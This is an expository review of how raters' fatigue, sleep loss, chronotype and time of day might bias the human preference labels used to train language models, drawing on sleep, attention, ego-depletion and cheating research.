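# Time of day and fatigue as hidden sources of variance in AI preference labels

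## What a preference label records, and how a rater's condition can enter it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn in two broad stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. In post-training, its developer turns it into an assistant, and many developers pay people to read two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Each recorded choice is a preference label, and the person who makes it is a rater. Raters differ in how well they have slept and what time they start work, and they may read less closely after a hundred comparisons than after ten. If these passing conditions (the rater's state, for short) push choices in a consistent direction, a model could learn preferences that partly reflect when its raters worked and how tired they were.

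### From a click to a trained model

A rater might see a prompt asking whether it is safe to reheat rice, along with two replies from the model being trained. Reply A is four paragraphs long and includes storage times and warnings, while reply B is two sentences. The rater clicks on A. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) represents the resulting record as four items: the prompt, the two replies, and a label that is 1 if the rater preferred the first reply and 0 otherwise. Some interfaces collect more. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an early one at the AI company Anthropic, where raters marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale and could add notes on the conversation. The developers still reduced the rating to a binary choice before training on it.

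The developer next fits a reward model, which gives every reply a score, by adjusting the scores until they predict the recorded choices as well as possible. This usually relies on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, in which the chance that a rater picks reply A over reply B depends only on the gap between their scores. During reinforcement learning, the language model then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A common shortcut, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the chosen and rejected replies.

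By either route, the rice label shifts the model slightly towards replies like A, whether the rater chose A for its accuracy, for its length, or because it was on the left and it was nearly lunchtime. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a course based on the book that the reward model compresses helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste into a single number, along with the rater's psychology and culture and the interface the rater used.

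### Where people still do the labelling

AI judges, which are language models instructed to pick the better reply, have taken over much of this work, largely because they cost so little. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) report that a human-labelled example costs about $1.30, while a synthetic one costs one to two cents, including both the conversation and the label. Synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every budget where they tried both. Human labels overtook synthetic data on helpfulness only at $13,000, and only for two of three base models. They never overtook it on summarization. The study also used an AI judge for scoring, which may have favored synthetic data somewhat.

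Published recipes vary in how much they rely on human raters. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes preference pairs that no human judged. In some, a large model's reply counts as better than a small model's, and in others a GPT model judges. DeepSeek has dropped the conventional reward model. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the language model itself judges replies against rubrics (written lists of criteria), with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) relied on a judge model trained on human labels, votes from the public comparison site Arena and synthetic safety examples, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) still lists newly collected preference data among the ingredients for chat behaviour. Anthropic reports in the system card for its 2026 models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference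 selection", among other tasks. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes human feedback as still central to post-training, alongside synthetic data. Nobody outside the companies knows the proportions of each. Lambert says in *Lecture 7* of the same course that the leading laboratories treat human preference data as a competitive moat.

In the pipeline of *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), software finds human-labelled pairs similar to each new pair and shows them to the AI judges as examples. A bias in the small set of human labels could therefore pass into a much larger set of machine labels.

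### Sensitivity and directional shift

One formula covers the main things a rater's state can do to a choice:

P(rater chooses A) = σ(β·Δr + b)

Here Δr is the quality of reply A minus the quality of reply B, β is the rater's sensitivity to that difference, and b is a directional shift towards A that does not depend on quality. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. It maps zero to one half, large positive numbers to nearly 1, and large negative numbers to nearly 0. With β = 1 and b = 0, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

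The shift b is only meaningful if "A" stands for a kind of reply, so we define A as the longer reply in every pair. A positive b then means that the rater favors longer replies beyond whatever length adds to quality. If a log recorded only "left" or "right" and the replies were placed at random, its totals would not reveal this preference. The table gives the probability that a rater chooses the longer reply.

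| Quality of longer reply minus shorter (Δr) | Rested: β = 1, b = 0 | Less sensitive: β = 0.5, b = 0 | Shifted towards length: β = 1, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| +1 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

Halving β moves the probabilities towards one half, so the rater still favours the better reply but less reliably. Adding b raises the probability of choosing the longer reply in every row. At Δr = −1, both altered raters pick the longer, worse reply 38% of the time, so from a log of only such pairs you could not tell a less reliable rater from one who favours length. You would need pairs with a range of quality gaps. Pairs of equal quality are especially useful because halving β leaves their probability at one half, while adding b raises it.

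Liu and colleagues, who list exhaustion among the causes of poor labels, model carelessness a little differently. They assume a rater judges a fraction η of the items carefully and flips a coin on the rest. With η = 0.8, this rater picks even an obviously better reply at most 90% of the time, whereas a rater with a low β still gets the obvious cases right. On close pairs, the two models predict nearly the same choices.

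The formula doesn't imply that tiredness produces a directional shift b; tiredness might only lower β. Directional shifts can also come from sources other than people. The GPT judge in *Olmo 3* tended to favor longer replies, as did the rule that ranked large models above small ones. But a fixed judge model's b doesn't change with the time of day.

### What averaging removes

The difference between β and b matters most when a developer pools many labels. For example, a developer might count how often raters choose the longer reply in evenly matched pairs. With b = 0, the expected share is 50%, and chance typically moves the observed share by about 5 percentage points in 100 labels and by half a point in 10,000. If a quarter of the labels instead come from hours when b = 0.5, the expected share becomes 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 62%, or 53%. Collecting more labels in the same proportions reduces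 the chance variation around 53% but doesn't bring the expected share back to 50%.

Low sensitivity does less damage, but raters with β = 0.5 need roughly four times as many comparisons as raters with β = 1 to establish, with the same confidence, that a reply with Δr = 1 is better. If all the labels came from raters with β = 0.5, the score gap in the fitted reward model would also shrink by half.

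Human preference labels are already noisy. In *Human or Synthetic?*, two authors labelled the same 50 comparisons for each task under the same instructions. They agreed on 80% for helpfulness and 60% for summarization, where coin flips would give about 50%. Liu and colleagues cite noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets. Lambert repeats a rule of thumb from early debates about AI feedback, that human preference data is "high-noise, low-bias" and synthetic data the reverse. The rule is reassuring because collecting more labels averages out this kind of noise. But a b that varied with the time of day would be an exception to the "low-bias" part.

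Averaging also depends on errors being independent, and a rater's errors may not be. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) stresses that an unrecorded influence can persist across many labels by one person. A rater who is tired at four o'clock is probably tired for the next twenty comparisons too. Even if tiredness pushed different raters in opposite directions, the errors would cancel only between raters, not within one rater's labels, so the errors in 100,000 labels from thirty people could average out far less well than the number of labels suggests.

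### Clock time, body time and time at work

"Tired in the afternoon" combines several variables. One is local hour, the clock time where the rater is, which can differ by hours from the server time in a log. At 14:00 Coordinated Universal Time on a January day, it is 9:00 in New York, 11:00 in São Paulo, 15:00 in Paris and 19:30 in Delhi. Preference datasets can span several time zones. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), for example, describes one with raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

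Circadian phase is a person's position in the body's cycle of roughly 24 hours. Daylight and habit keep this cycle loosely in step with the clock, but a night worker's phase may differ by hours from that of their neighbours. Chronotype is a lasting tendency to be most alert early or late in the day, so people with different chronotypes can be at different phases at the same local hour. Time awake is measured from waking, and time on task from the start of work or the last break. Position in a sequence is measured in items rather than minutes, so a rater's eightieth comparison of the day has the same position whether they took two hours or six to reach it.

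Most of these rise together on an ordinary working day. Suppose a rater wakes at 7:00, works from 9:00 to 17:00 with lunch from 13:00 to 14:00, and labels 20 comparisons an hour.

| Local hour | Hours awake | Time on task (hours) | Comparisons already labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 11:00 | 4 | 2 | 40 |
| 13:00, before lunch | 6 | 4 | 80 |
| 14:00, after lunch | 7 | 0 | 80 |
| 15:00 | 8 | 1 | 100 |
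| 17:00 | 10 | 3 | 140 |

Until lunch, this rater's hours awake equal the local hour minus 7, time on task equals the local hour minus 9, and position is 20 times the time on task. Circadian phase advances at almost the same rate. If the rater's b, the taste for longer replies, grows by 0.06 an hour over the morning, time on task could account for all of the increase, and so could time awake. Fatigue could also add 0.10 an hour while the body clock subtracts 0.04. Every split that adds up to 0.06 fits the morning's labels equally well, and more mornings on the same schedule would not help, because these variables would rise together on each of them.

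Lunch resets time on task to zero at 14:00 while the other variables keep increasing. This is an imperfect natural experiment, because lunch also ends hunger and comes at the same hour every day. Comparisons between raters who wake at different times are confounded by chronotype, since early risers are not a random sample of people.

Changes in the work supplied to raters can also produce a trend in the labels over longer periods. Lambert describes a typical contract in which a data vendor delivers labels in weekly batches for six weeks, and developers prefer comparisons between replies from a recent version of their own model. A rater may therefore be reading different replies in week six than in week one, and following revised instructions. Separating any of these influences requires deliberately varying start times, breaks or the order of items.

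### What "hidden" means

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as any information that affects preference labels but is not an input to the reward model. One of its examples is very similar to time of day: raters' preferences might depend on the day of the week or the month of the year while the model ignores the date. A rater's identity is also hidden context, because developers usually combine the data anonymously, and so is random error. Rater state fits the definition too. The reward model receives a prompt and two replies, so any effect of the hour on the rater's choice can only end up in the scores for the text.

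An auditor with the right records could still detect an influence that is hidden from the reward model. Public datasets vary in whether they include such records. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) introduces a dataset of 6,858 votes by Arena users on pairs of websites built by AI agents. Each record contains the user's prompt, the two agents' work traces, the two finished websites and the vote. The listed fields don't include the voter, session or hour. The team must have had some timing data, since it kept only votes from users who had spent between 60 seconds and ten minutes with the websites.

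Some datasets keep richer records. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref, which has extensive metadata and four labels for each of 10,461 comparisons, supplied by a pool of 227 raters. The paper's experiments could group these labels by rater. In the five-country dataset, the median rater made 67 comparisons. Rater identifiers let an analyst compare the same rater's labels across occasions. A study of fatigue also needs the local time of each label and a record of when each session began and ended.

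Outsiders lack even basic information about the raters and preference data behind the best-known commercial models. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites Chalkidis's finding that developers of major models virtually stopped reporting raters' backgrounds or training after 2022. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all their human preference data together with the methods behind it. Developers often buy labels from vendors, so the vendor may have the session records, if anyone kept them.

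## The body clock, sleep loss and long work: effects on attention and choice

Time awake and position in the body's daily cycle change together on an ordinary working day, and sleep researchers have spent four decades separating their effects. The experiments give a fair idea of when a rater is likely to be alert, but they are less informative about which reply a drowsy rater would pick. The best guide to that is research on mental effort, which is more disputed.

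### The two-process account of alertness

Borbély (2022), in *The two‐process model of sleep regulation*, traces the standard account to animal experiments on the rhythm of sleep and waking. In this model, sleep pressure builds while a person is awake and declines during sleep. The body clock separately produces a drive to stay awake that rises and falls over about 24 hours, whether or not the person sleeps.

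The 1984 version of the model puts numbers on sleep pressure. If S runs from 0 to 1, S₀ is its starting value and t is time in hours, then:

Awake: S(t) = 1 − (1 − S₀)·e^(−t/18.2)

Asleep: S(t) = S₀·e^(−t/4.2)

Pressure therefore rises quickly in the first hours after waking and more slowly later. The table gives the results of these equations for three raters who woke at 7:00. The day worker and the short sleeper each keep the same hours every day, while the night worker normally works days and is starting a first night shift.

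| Rater | Local hour | Hours awake | Sleep pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day worker, 8 hours' sleep | 9:00 | 2 | 0.19 |
| Day worker, 8 hours' sleep | 17:00 | 10 | 0.48 |
| Short sleeper, 6 hours' sleep | 9:00 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Short sleeper, 6 hours' sleep | 17:00 | 10 | 0.52 |
| First night shift | 22:00 | 15 | 0.60 |
| First night shift | 6:00 | 23 | 0.74 |

The day worker's sleep pressure more than doubles between 9:00 and 17:00, but alertness doesn't necessarily fall by a similar amount. Dijk (2026), in *Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model*, reports that the circadian drive to stay awake peaks at about 22:00, not in the afternoon as the model's developers originally thought, and is weakest at about 6:00. This drive therefore strengthens during office hours as sleep pressure grows, and the corrected model predicts fairly steady alertness. A mid-afternoon dip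 is a partial exception, since people in Dijk's nap studies fell asleep quickly at that time.

At 6:00, a night worker's sleep pressure is high and the body clock does least to offset it. To measure the two influences separately, researchers put volunteers on a schedule too far from 24 hours for the body clock to follow. One such "day" lasted almost 43 hours, about 28.5 of them awake, so the volunteers took the same timed test, matching symbols to digits, at many combinations of time awake and circadian phase. Dijk reports that 25 hours awake did little harm to performance at 22:00. At 6:00, performance was still reasonably good after five to ten hours awake but very poor after 20 to 25.

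The two influences therefore multiply each other's effects rather than adding up. Giving every 6:00 label the same correction would overcorrect for a rater who had just got up and undercorrect for one at the end of a night shift. Raters are also likely to start later night shifts short of sleep, because people who go to bed in the morning tend to sleep badly after the first few hours.

The model is least accurate for the short sleeper. It predicts only slightly more sleep pressure than in the day worker, levelling off after a few days. Slow brain waves during sleep, which the model treats as a measure of sleep pressure, match this prediction, rising by only 6% after seven nights with six hours in bed. But according to Dijk, daytime performance kept getting worse. Two raters could therefore start at the same hour, after the same time awake, and still perform differently because one had slept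 less over the previous week.

### How much attention suffers

The usual test of sustained attention is the psychomotor vigilance task. A person presses a button as fast as possible each time a timer starts, typically for about ten minutes. *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research on how attention fades during long tasks, attributes the test's popularity partly to how little people improve with practice. Researchers commonly count any response slower than half a second as a lapse.

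A single short night clearly affects performance on this test. In *Novel Measures to Assess the Effects of Partial Sleep Deprivation*, 18 people took an average of 336 milliseconds to respond after normal sleep and 375 after a short night. The paper reports an effect size of d = 1.03, which is the average slowing divided by how much the slowing varied between people. Dividing by the ordinary spread in people's reaction times instead gives about 0.75, which is still large. Accuracy fell only from 99% to 97%. In a similar experiment, reported in *The impact of sleep loss on sustained and transient attention*, 24 people slept 5.0 hours instead of 7.8. Their response speed fell by about 10%, and they had more lapses.

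Repeated short nights do more damage. *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003) assigned 66 volunteers to three, five, seven or nine hours in bed each night for a week. In the three-hour group, lapses increased steadily across all seven days. *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction* compared five hours with 6.5. Lapses rose at the same rate in both groups during the first week. In the second week, the rate more than doubled in the five-hour group and hardly changed in the 6.5-hour group. People on short sleep also seem largely unaware of how far they have declined, so asking raters whether they feel fit to work would miss many who are impaired.

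Even after a night without sleep, the hour may matter little within an ordinary day. *Quantifying Cognitive Impairment After Sleep Deprivation at Different Times of Day* tested people at 8:00, 12:30 and 16:30 after such a night. They had more lapses in attention than before, but the number of lapses did not differ between the three times.

It's hard to say how much of this carries over to preference labels. Even a half-second lapse in attention hurts performance when the task is to press a button the moment a timer starts, whereas a rater can reread a paragraph. More complex abilities also seem to hold up better. *Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance* reports larger effects of sleep loss on alertness and sustained attention than on working memory, and performance declined no more on harder versions of the memory task than on easy ones. A tired rater who skims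 past the one false sentence in a long reply would have a lower sensitivity β, but there is no way to convert 39 milliseconds into a value of β. The reaction-time results also give no reason to expect a directional shift b.

### Thinking at one's preferred hour

Research on chronotype gives more reason to expect a time-of-day effect. Its central claim is that morning types think better in the morning and evening types later in the day, which is called the synchrony effect. May, Hasher and Healey (2023) argue for this effect in *For Whom (and When) the Time Bell Tolls*. They argue that people are worse at suppressing distractions and automatic responses at their off-peak hours, so the effect should appear in tasks that need careful analysis and largely disappear in well-practised ones.

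Some of the studies they review used tasks similar to a rater's. In one, older adults read an advertisement for a pain reliever. Strong arguments persuaded them at their peak hours, while attractive images had more influence off-peak. In another, young adults tested off-peak were less likely to distinguish credible product reviews from reviews supplied by the producer. May and colleagues also list flattery among the tactics that work better off-peak. If the same held for raters, the result would be a positive b towards flattering or well-presented replies.

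However, the synchrony effect itself is not well established. A systematic review by Chauhan, Vanova and colleagues (2025), *Chronotype and synchrony effects in human cognitive performance*, found evidence of it in 29 of 64 studies (45%) of adults aged 18 to 45. If there were no effect and each study ran a single test, about 5% would find one by chance. The chance rate is higher than that because studies often include several tasks, and the review counted an effect in either morning or evening types. Journals' preference for positive results could inflate the count further. The evidence for older adults is stronger, with an effect in 10 of 12 studies.

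Results from individual experiments are also mixed. *The role of chronotype* (Martínez-Pérez, Palmero and colleagues, 2020) found the synchrony effect on both attention tasks in 16 evening types, but only inconsistently in 18 morning types. *Exploring synchrony effects in performance on tasks involving cognitive inhibition* (2023) tested young adults online, so it is perhaps the most relevant to raters who work from home. It found no synchrony effect on suppressing responses, resisting interference or switching between tasks.

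May and colleagues attribute many of the failures to study design. Some studies included people with no strong preference for either end of the day, which dilutes the effect, or let participants choose their own hours. Others compared broad blocks of time, so a "morning" and an "afternoon" session might be only an hour or two apart. These objections are reasonable, but the same conditions among raters would limit how much the effect could matter for labels. Among 23,725 students at Michigan State University, 62% had no strong preference, 31% were evening types and fewer than 8% were morning types. In a similar pool of raters, any synchrony effect would come mostly from evening types working early. In a pool of people over 60, where 65–70% are morning types, it would come mostly from morning types working in the late afternoon. Raters who choose their own hours might avoid much of the problem.

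Sleep loss also complicates the interpretation. An evening type who gets up for an 8:00 test may be both off-peak and short of sleep. *Sustained wakefulness and visual attention* tested people at 8:00 and again at 2:00 the next morning, after 18 hours awake. Only the evening types had slowed down by the second test, which is the opposite of a synchrony effect. The paper suggests that they had started the day with a larger sleep debt.

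Chronotype may also affect how well people tolerate long work. In *The Vigilance Decrement in Executive Function Is Attenuated*, participants responded to most items on a screen but had to hold back on a few. When the instructions stressed precision, morning types became worse at holding back as the task went on, but only in the evening session. The experiment had just 27 participants, so it is weak evidence for a general rule, but it suggests that an average effect of time on task could hide a larger effect in people working at a time of day that doesn't suit their chronotype.

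### Three accounts of fatigue from mental work

A well-rested rater can still get tired from comparing replies. One explanation is that work uses up a limited resource needed for self-control. Psychologists call the resulting state ego depletion. In a typical experiment, some participants do a task that demands self-control while others do an easy version, and then everyone does a second demanding task. An early meta-analysis of 198 such tests found a medium-to-large effect on performance in the second task.

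The best-known replication, by Martin Hagger and colleagues in 2016, found almost no effect (d = 0.04) across 23 laboratories and about 2,100 participants. At that size, a randomly chosen participant from the depleted group would do worse than one from the control group about 51% of the time.

Defenders of the theory replied that the replication had failed to deplete anyone. In the original letter "e" task, participants first responded to every "e", which formed a habit they had to resist when they later responded to only some words containing an "e". The replication used a computerised version that left out the first phase. Later multi-laboratory projects tried to meet such objections, and some found no effect while others found a small one. In the largest, which Kathleen Vohs and colleagues published in 2021, 36 laboratories chose between two procedures designed to give depletion a fair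 test. The main analysis found d = 0.06, which was not statistically significant.

The theory finds no more support in studies of choice than in studies of performance. Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2019), in *No Effect of Ego Depletion on Risk Taking*, ran one of the 23 laboratories and added a set of gambles at the end of the session. They then ran two larger studies, one with a different depletion task and one, with 1,389 participants, that restored the missing habit phase. Depleted participants reported more fatigue than the control group in both larger studies, but their choices did not differ significantly in any of the three, so feeling tired is evidently a poor guide to whether someone is choosing differently.

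One remaining defence of depletion is that motivation can mask it. Koppel and colleagues describe an experiment in which depleted participants drank less of a bad-tasting drink than others when the pay was low, but just as much when it was high. Their own studies used gambles for real money, which might also have masked depletion. They doubt that this explains everything, since earlier studies with real money had found effects in both directions. A more basic limitation here is that depletion tasks usually last minutes. The replications are good evidence against a strong effect of brief self-control, but we can't infer from them what happens in the sixth hour of a shift.

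Other researchers have dropped the idea of a resource that runs out. On the opportunity-cost account, the feeling of effort reflects the value of other things the mind could be doing. On this account, a rater on the hundredth comparison could still read closely but is less willing to. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) combine this idea with rational inattention to derive predictions for nurses giving telephone advice. Rational inattention is an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of more information against the mental effort of getting it. In their model, fatigue increases that effort, so a tired person plans to take in less information and relies more on what they already believed.

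The two accounts are compatible. The opportunity cost account offers a reason why attention becomes harder to sustain during long work, and rational inattention describes what people should choose when that happens.

### What the accounts predict for a paired comparison

Rational inattention can be written in the same form as the earlier formula for a rater's choice. In the standard version of the theory, the probability of choosing reply A is:

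P(rater chooses A) = σ(Δr/λ + ln(p/(1−p)))

Here λ is the cost of information and p is the share of all comparisons in which the rater picks A. Sensitivity β is therefore 1/λ, and the directional shift b is ln(p/(1−p)). Because p depends on both λ and the rater's prior beliefs, a tired rater's β and b can change together.

Suppose a rater knows that the longer reply is better by one unit in 60% of pairs and worse by one unit in the rest. The theory then predicts the following.

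| Cost of information (λ) | Sensitivity (β) | Longer reply chosen, all pairs | Longer reply chosen when it is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 63% | 19% |
| 1 | 1 | 72% | 48% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 91% | 86% |

When λ goes above about 2.5, this rater stops reading and always picks the longer reply, which is the better one 60% of the time. As reading takes more effort, the rater relies more on a mild, accurate expectation that longer replies are better, without acquiring a new taste for length. If the rater instead believed that longer and shorter replies were equally likely to be better, b would stay at zero and fatigue would only lower β.

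The next table lists what each theory implies for preference labels. The entries are inferences, because nobody developed these theories to explain such labels.

| | Depleted resource | Opportunity cost | Rational inattention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity β | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Default choice | The automatic response, such as the left-hand or more polished reply | Whatever takes least effort, such as the left-hand reply if the rater reads it first | The kind of reply the rater already expects to be better |
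| Answer speed | Faster if the rater gives in to a first impression | Faster | Faster or slower |
| Ties, where allowed | More, if a tie feels like the easy answer | More, if a tie saves work | More, if the rater expects ties to be common or safe |
| What should help without a rest | Higher stakes, at least for a while | Higher stakes or more interesting work | Higher stakes or replies that are easier to compare |

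A fall in β can't distinguish the accounts, since all of them predict it and sleepiness could also produce it. Answer speed is only slightly more helpful. Andersson and colleagues point out that tired people might gather less information and finish sooner, or might need longer to take in each piece of it. A rise in ties is also ambiguous and depends heavily on the interface. If raters must write a justification when they choose a winner but not when they declare a tie, any of the accounts could explain why tired raters declare more ties.

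Offering raters a bonus can't separate rational inattention from depletion if motivation can compensate for depletion, because both theories then predict that the bonus will help. The theories differ most clearly on which reply tired raters will favour by default. Suppose a batch of comparisons contains many padded replies, and raters learn that the shorter reply is usually better. Rational inattention predicts that fatigue will then push them towards short replies. A depletion theorist might instead assume that raters automatically treat length as a sign of quality, in which case fatigue should keep pushing them towards long ones.

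The effect on the reward model also depends on which default a tired rater falls back on. If the software places replies at random, a habit of picking the left-hand one only lowers the average β, but a habit of picking the longer, more polished or more flattering one shifts the labels in a consistent direction that the reward model can learn.

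## Honesty and moral judgement at different hours

Cheating experiments can test fairly directly whether behaviour shifts in one direction over the day. The experimenter decides in advance which answer pays more, then counts how often people give that answer when it is false. One set of experiments in 2014 suggested that people cheat more in the afternoon than in the morning. Later tests have given mixed results, with an average effect close to zero. Moral judgement is nearer to what raters do, but there are fewer studies of it and they are harder to interpret.

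### The morning morality effect

In *The Morning Morality Effect*, Kouchaki and Smith (2014) proposed that everyday decisions and acts of restraint wear down self-control, which leaves people more open to temptation later in the day. They were applying the theory of ego depletion, which large replications later cast doubt on. They ran four experiments.

| Experiment | People analysed | Opportunity to cheat | Morning | Afternoon | p |
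|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 students | Saying that the better-paid side of a square held more dots, on 34 trials where it clearly held fewer | 20.1 | 24.3 | 0.044 |
| 2 | 62 students | The same | 15.7 | 19.9 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 102 US adults online | Sending a partner a false message for 50 cents instead of a true one for 25 | 43% | 65% | 0.030 |
| 4 | 48 US adults online | Claiming to have solved puzzles, ten of which had no solution | 2.6 | 4.5 | 0.018 |

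The dots task has much the same form as a preference label. A square divided by a diagonal line appeared for one second, and the participant chose the side with more dots. "Right" paid 5 cents and "left" paid half a cent, whether or not the answer was correct. On the 50 of 100 trials where it was unclear which side had more dots, afternoon participants chose the right more often than morning participants in both experiments. Someone who had only become worse at seeing the dots would have no obvious reason to do this, so the result looks like a larger b towards the better-paid answer rather than only a lower β.

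The effect may be smaller than these experiments suggest. In the first two, students chose their own sessions, and less honest students may have preferred afternoons. The online experiments assigned people to sessions at random, but 27 of 130 people in the third experiment and 20 of 70 in the fourth never completed the second part. If honest people were more likely to drop out of the afternoon session than the morning one, that would explain some of the gap.

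The differences are also large, at roughly 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations, and the samples are small. Even if the true difference were half a standard deviation, four experiments of these sizes would all reach significance less than one time in ten. The fact that all four did is probably due partly to luck, or to choices about what to analyse and report.

The evidence for the proposed causes is weaker still. In the third experiment, Kouchaki and Smith tested for depleted self-control by asking people which magazine they would rather read. In the afternoon, 59% chose the celebrity magazine *People* over *The New York Review of Books*, compared with 41% in the morning, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.075). Afternoon participants did report more mental fatigue than morning participants, but about the same mood.

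In the second experiment, students completed word fragments such as "_ _ R A L", which could become "moral" or "coral". They produced an average of 0.65 moral words out of a possible two in the morning and 0.23 in the afternoon. Kouchaki and Smith concluded that people notice moral issues less in the afternoon and therefore cheat more. This matters for labelling because a rater who overlooked an ethical problem might prefer a harmful reply. But the students completed the fragments after the dots task, so those who had just cheated might have been avoiding moral words, which would reverse the proposed causal order.

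### Larks, owls and clock genes

Brian Gunia, Christopher Barnes and Sunita Sah replied with *The Morality of Larks and Owls* (2014), which considered chronotype. They reasoned that evening types should also behave worse later in the day if sleep pressure mattered most, but better in the evening than in the morning if the body clock did.

Their first study tested 48 MBA students and paid them for correct answers to maths problems, according to Fox News. All the students worked in the morning. The Association for Psychological Science's *Virtuous Rhythms* reported that about one in five morning types cheated, compared with well over half of the evening types. This result alone can't show that the hour matters, since evening types might cheat more all day.

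The second study dealt with that problem by assigning 142 people at random to an early-morning or midnight session. Participants rolled a die in private and reported the result, with higher numbers paying more. Honest reports should average 3.5. Smithsonian Magazine's *Morning People May Act Less Ethically at Night* gives these averages:

| | 7:00–8:30 | Midnight–1:30 |
|---|---|---|
| Morning types | 3.86 | 4.55 |
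| Evening types | 4.23 | 3.80 |

The pattern fits the body-clock prediction, but the averages are imprecise. With 142 people spread over four groups, chance alone would typically move each average by about 0.3.

If the result is right, the effect of the hour on a group depends on its mix of morning and evening types. An equal mix would average 4.05 in the morning and 4.18 at midnight, which is nearly the same. With four evening types to every morning type, roughly the ratio among the Michigan State students, the averages would be 4.16 and 3.95, so the group would cheat more in the morning. An average over a pool of raters could therefore hide opposite changes in the two types.

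Smith and Kouchaki (2014) responded in the same journal with *Does the morning morality effect hold true only for morning people?* Isaac Smith then joined Ingram, Ay and colleagues (2016) to test both ideas together in *Molecular insights into chronotype and time-of-day effects on decision-making*. They gave 139 students a puzzle task like the one in the fourth experiment, either in the morning or in the late afternoon or evening. The main analysis covered the 72 students who were clear morning or evening types. Those tested later claimed to have solved an average of 2.52 of the eight unsolvable puzzles, compared with 1.84 for those tested in the morning. After accounting for chronotype, neither the effect of the hour (p = 0.12) nor its interaction with chronotype (p = 0.35) was significant. A simpler comparison that ignored chronotype gave p = 0.08, which the paper describes as roughly replicating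 the original finding.

The team also estimated the phase of some participants' body clocks from the activity of two genes in their hair follicles, sampled at 8:00, 16:00 and midnight. They classified 16 people as having early clocks and eight as having late ones. Among these 24, the effect of hour did depend on clock type (p = 0.04). False claims rose from 1.00 in the morning to 2.75 later in the day among people with early clocks, and fell from 3.33 to 1.33 among those with late clocks.

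This subsample can justify a larger study, but it is too small to be conclusive. The late-clock group had only eight people across two sessions, and its later average of 1.33 has a standard error of 1.33. The fall within that group was not significant (p = 0.14). The paper also contains twelve main tests, covering chronotype, hour and their interaction for two tasks and two ways of classifying people. If none of these effects existed, twelve tests at the 0.05 level would still produce 0.6 false positives on average.

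Ingram and colleagues interpret the interaction as a sign that differences in clock phase drive the effect and that questionnaires capture these differences less well. They may be right, but they took hair samples from people with pronounced morning or evening preferences, and most fell into the same category by either method (71% of morning types and 89% of evening types). The two analyses may therefore differ mainly in which people they include.

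### Larger tests and a pooled estimate

Roeser, McGregor and colleagues (2016), in *The Dark Triad of personality and unethical behavior*, gave 195 people online versions of both the message task and the puzzle task, either between 7:00 and 10:00 or between 16:00 and 19:00. Time of day did not predict cheating on either task. On the puzzles, the two groups differed by about 0.1 false claims out of a possible seven, with a margin of error of about 0.5 either way, which is hard to reconcile with the original difference of 1.85 out of ten. However, participants again chose their own sessions, and they made so few false claims overall (1.15 on average) that a small effect would have been hard to detect.

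Roeser and colleagues also asked participants how alert, sleepy and weary they felt. Those who reported more energy were less likely to send the false message, but the evening and morning groups reported about the same energy. This is what we would expect if a person's condition affects honesty and time of day predicts that condition poorly. The correlation between energy and honesty was modest (p = 0.02), so it needs a proper test.

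In *Cheating customers in grocery stores* (2019), assistants posing as foreigners bought snacks in 259 Prague shops, in the morning or the evening, and gave cashiers a chance to keep some of their change. In *To Tell the Truth* (2017), Mozgai, Lucas and Gratch studied how truthful people are with virtual agents. In *No effect of time of day on dishonest behavior*, Jiang, Gong and colleagues count both among follow-up studies whose results are mixed overall.

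Jiang and colleagues then added their own data, first correlating time of day with cheating in four samples with a total of 2,025 people. Of these, 1,720 came from one community sample, in which the correlation was −0.035, or very slightly less cheating later in the day. The correlations in the student samples were all positive, but only one was significant, on one of three tasks that 72 students completed.

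The next tests randomly assigned participants to sessions from 8:00 to 11:00 or from 15:00 to 18:00. 315 students cheated more in the afternoon (p = 0.046), while 559 male offenders tended to cheat more in the morning (p = 0.052). Kouchaki and Smith's theory doesn't predict the second result. Their fourth experiment had suggested that the effect is weaker in people who readily excuse their own wrongdoing, so if offenders are such people, the effect should have been smaller but not reversed.

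Finally, the team pooled 32 samples with a total of 6,792 people and estimated an effect of g = 0.056 (95% confidence interval −0.025 to 0.136, p = 0.175). Like d, g measures a difference in standard deviations. At the central estimate, a randomly chosen afternoon participant would cheat more than a morning participant about 52% of the time, rising to 54% at the top of the interval. An experiment would need about 5,000 people at each time of day to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.056, whereas the original experiments had between 21 and about 50.

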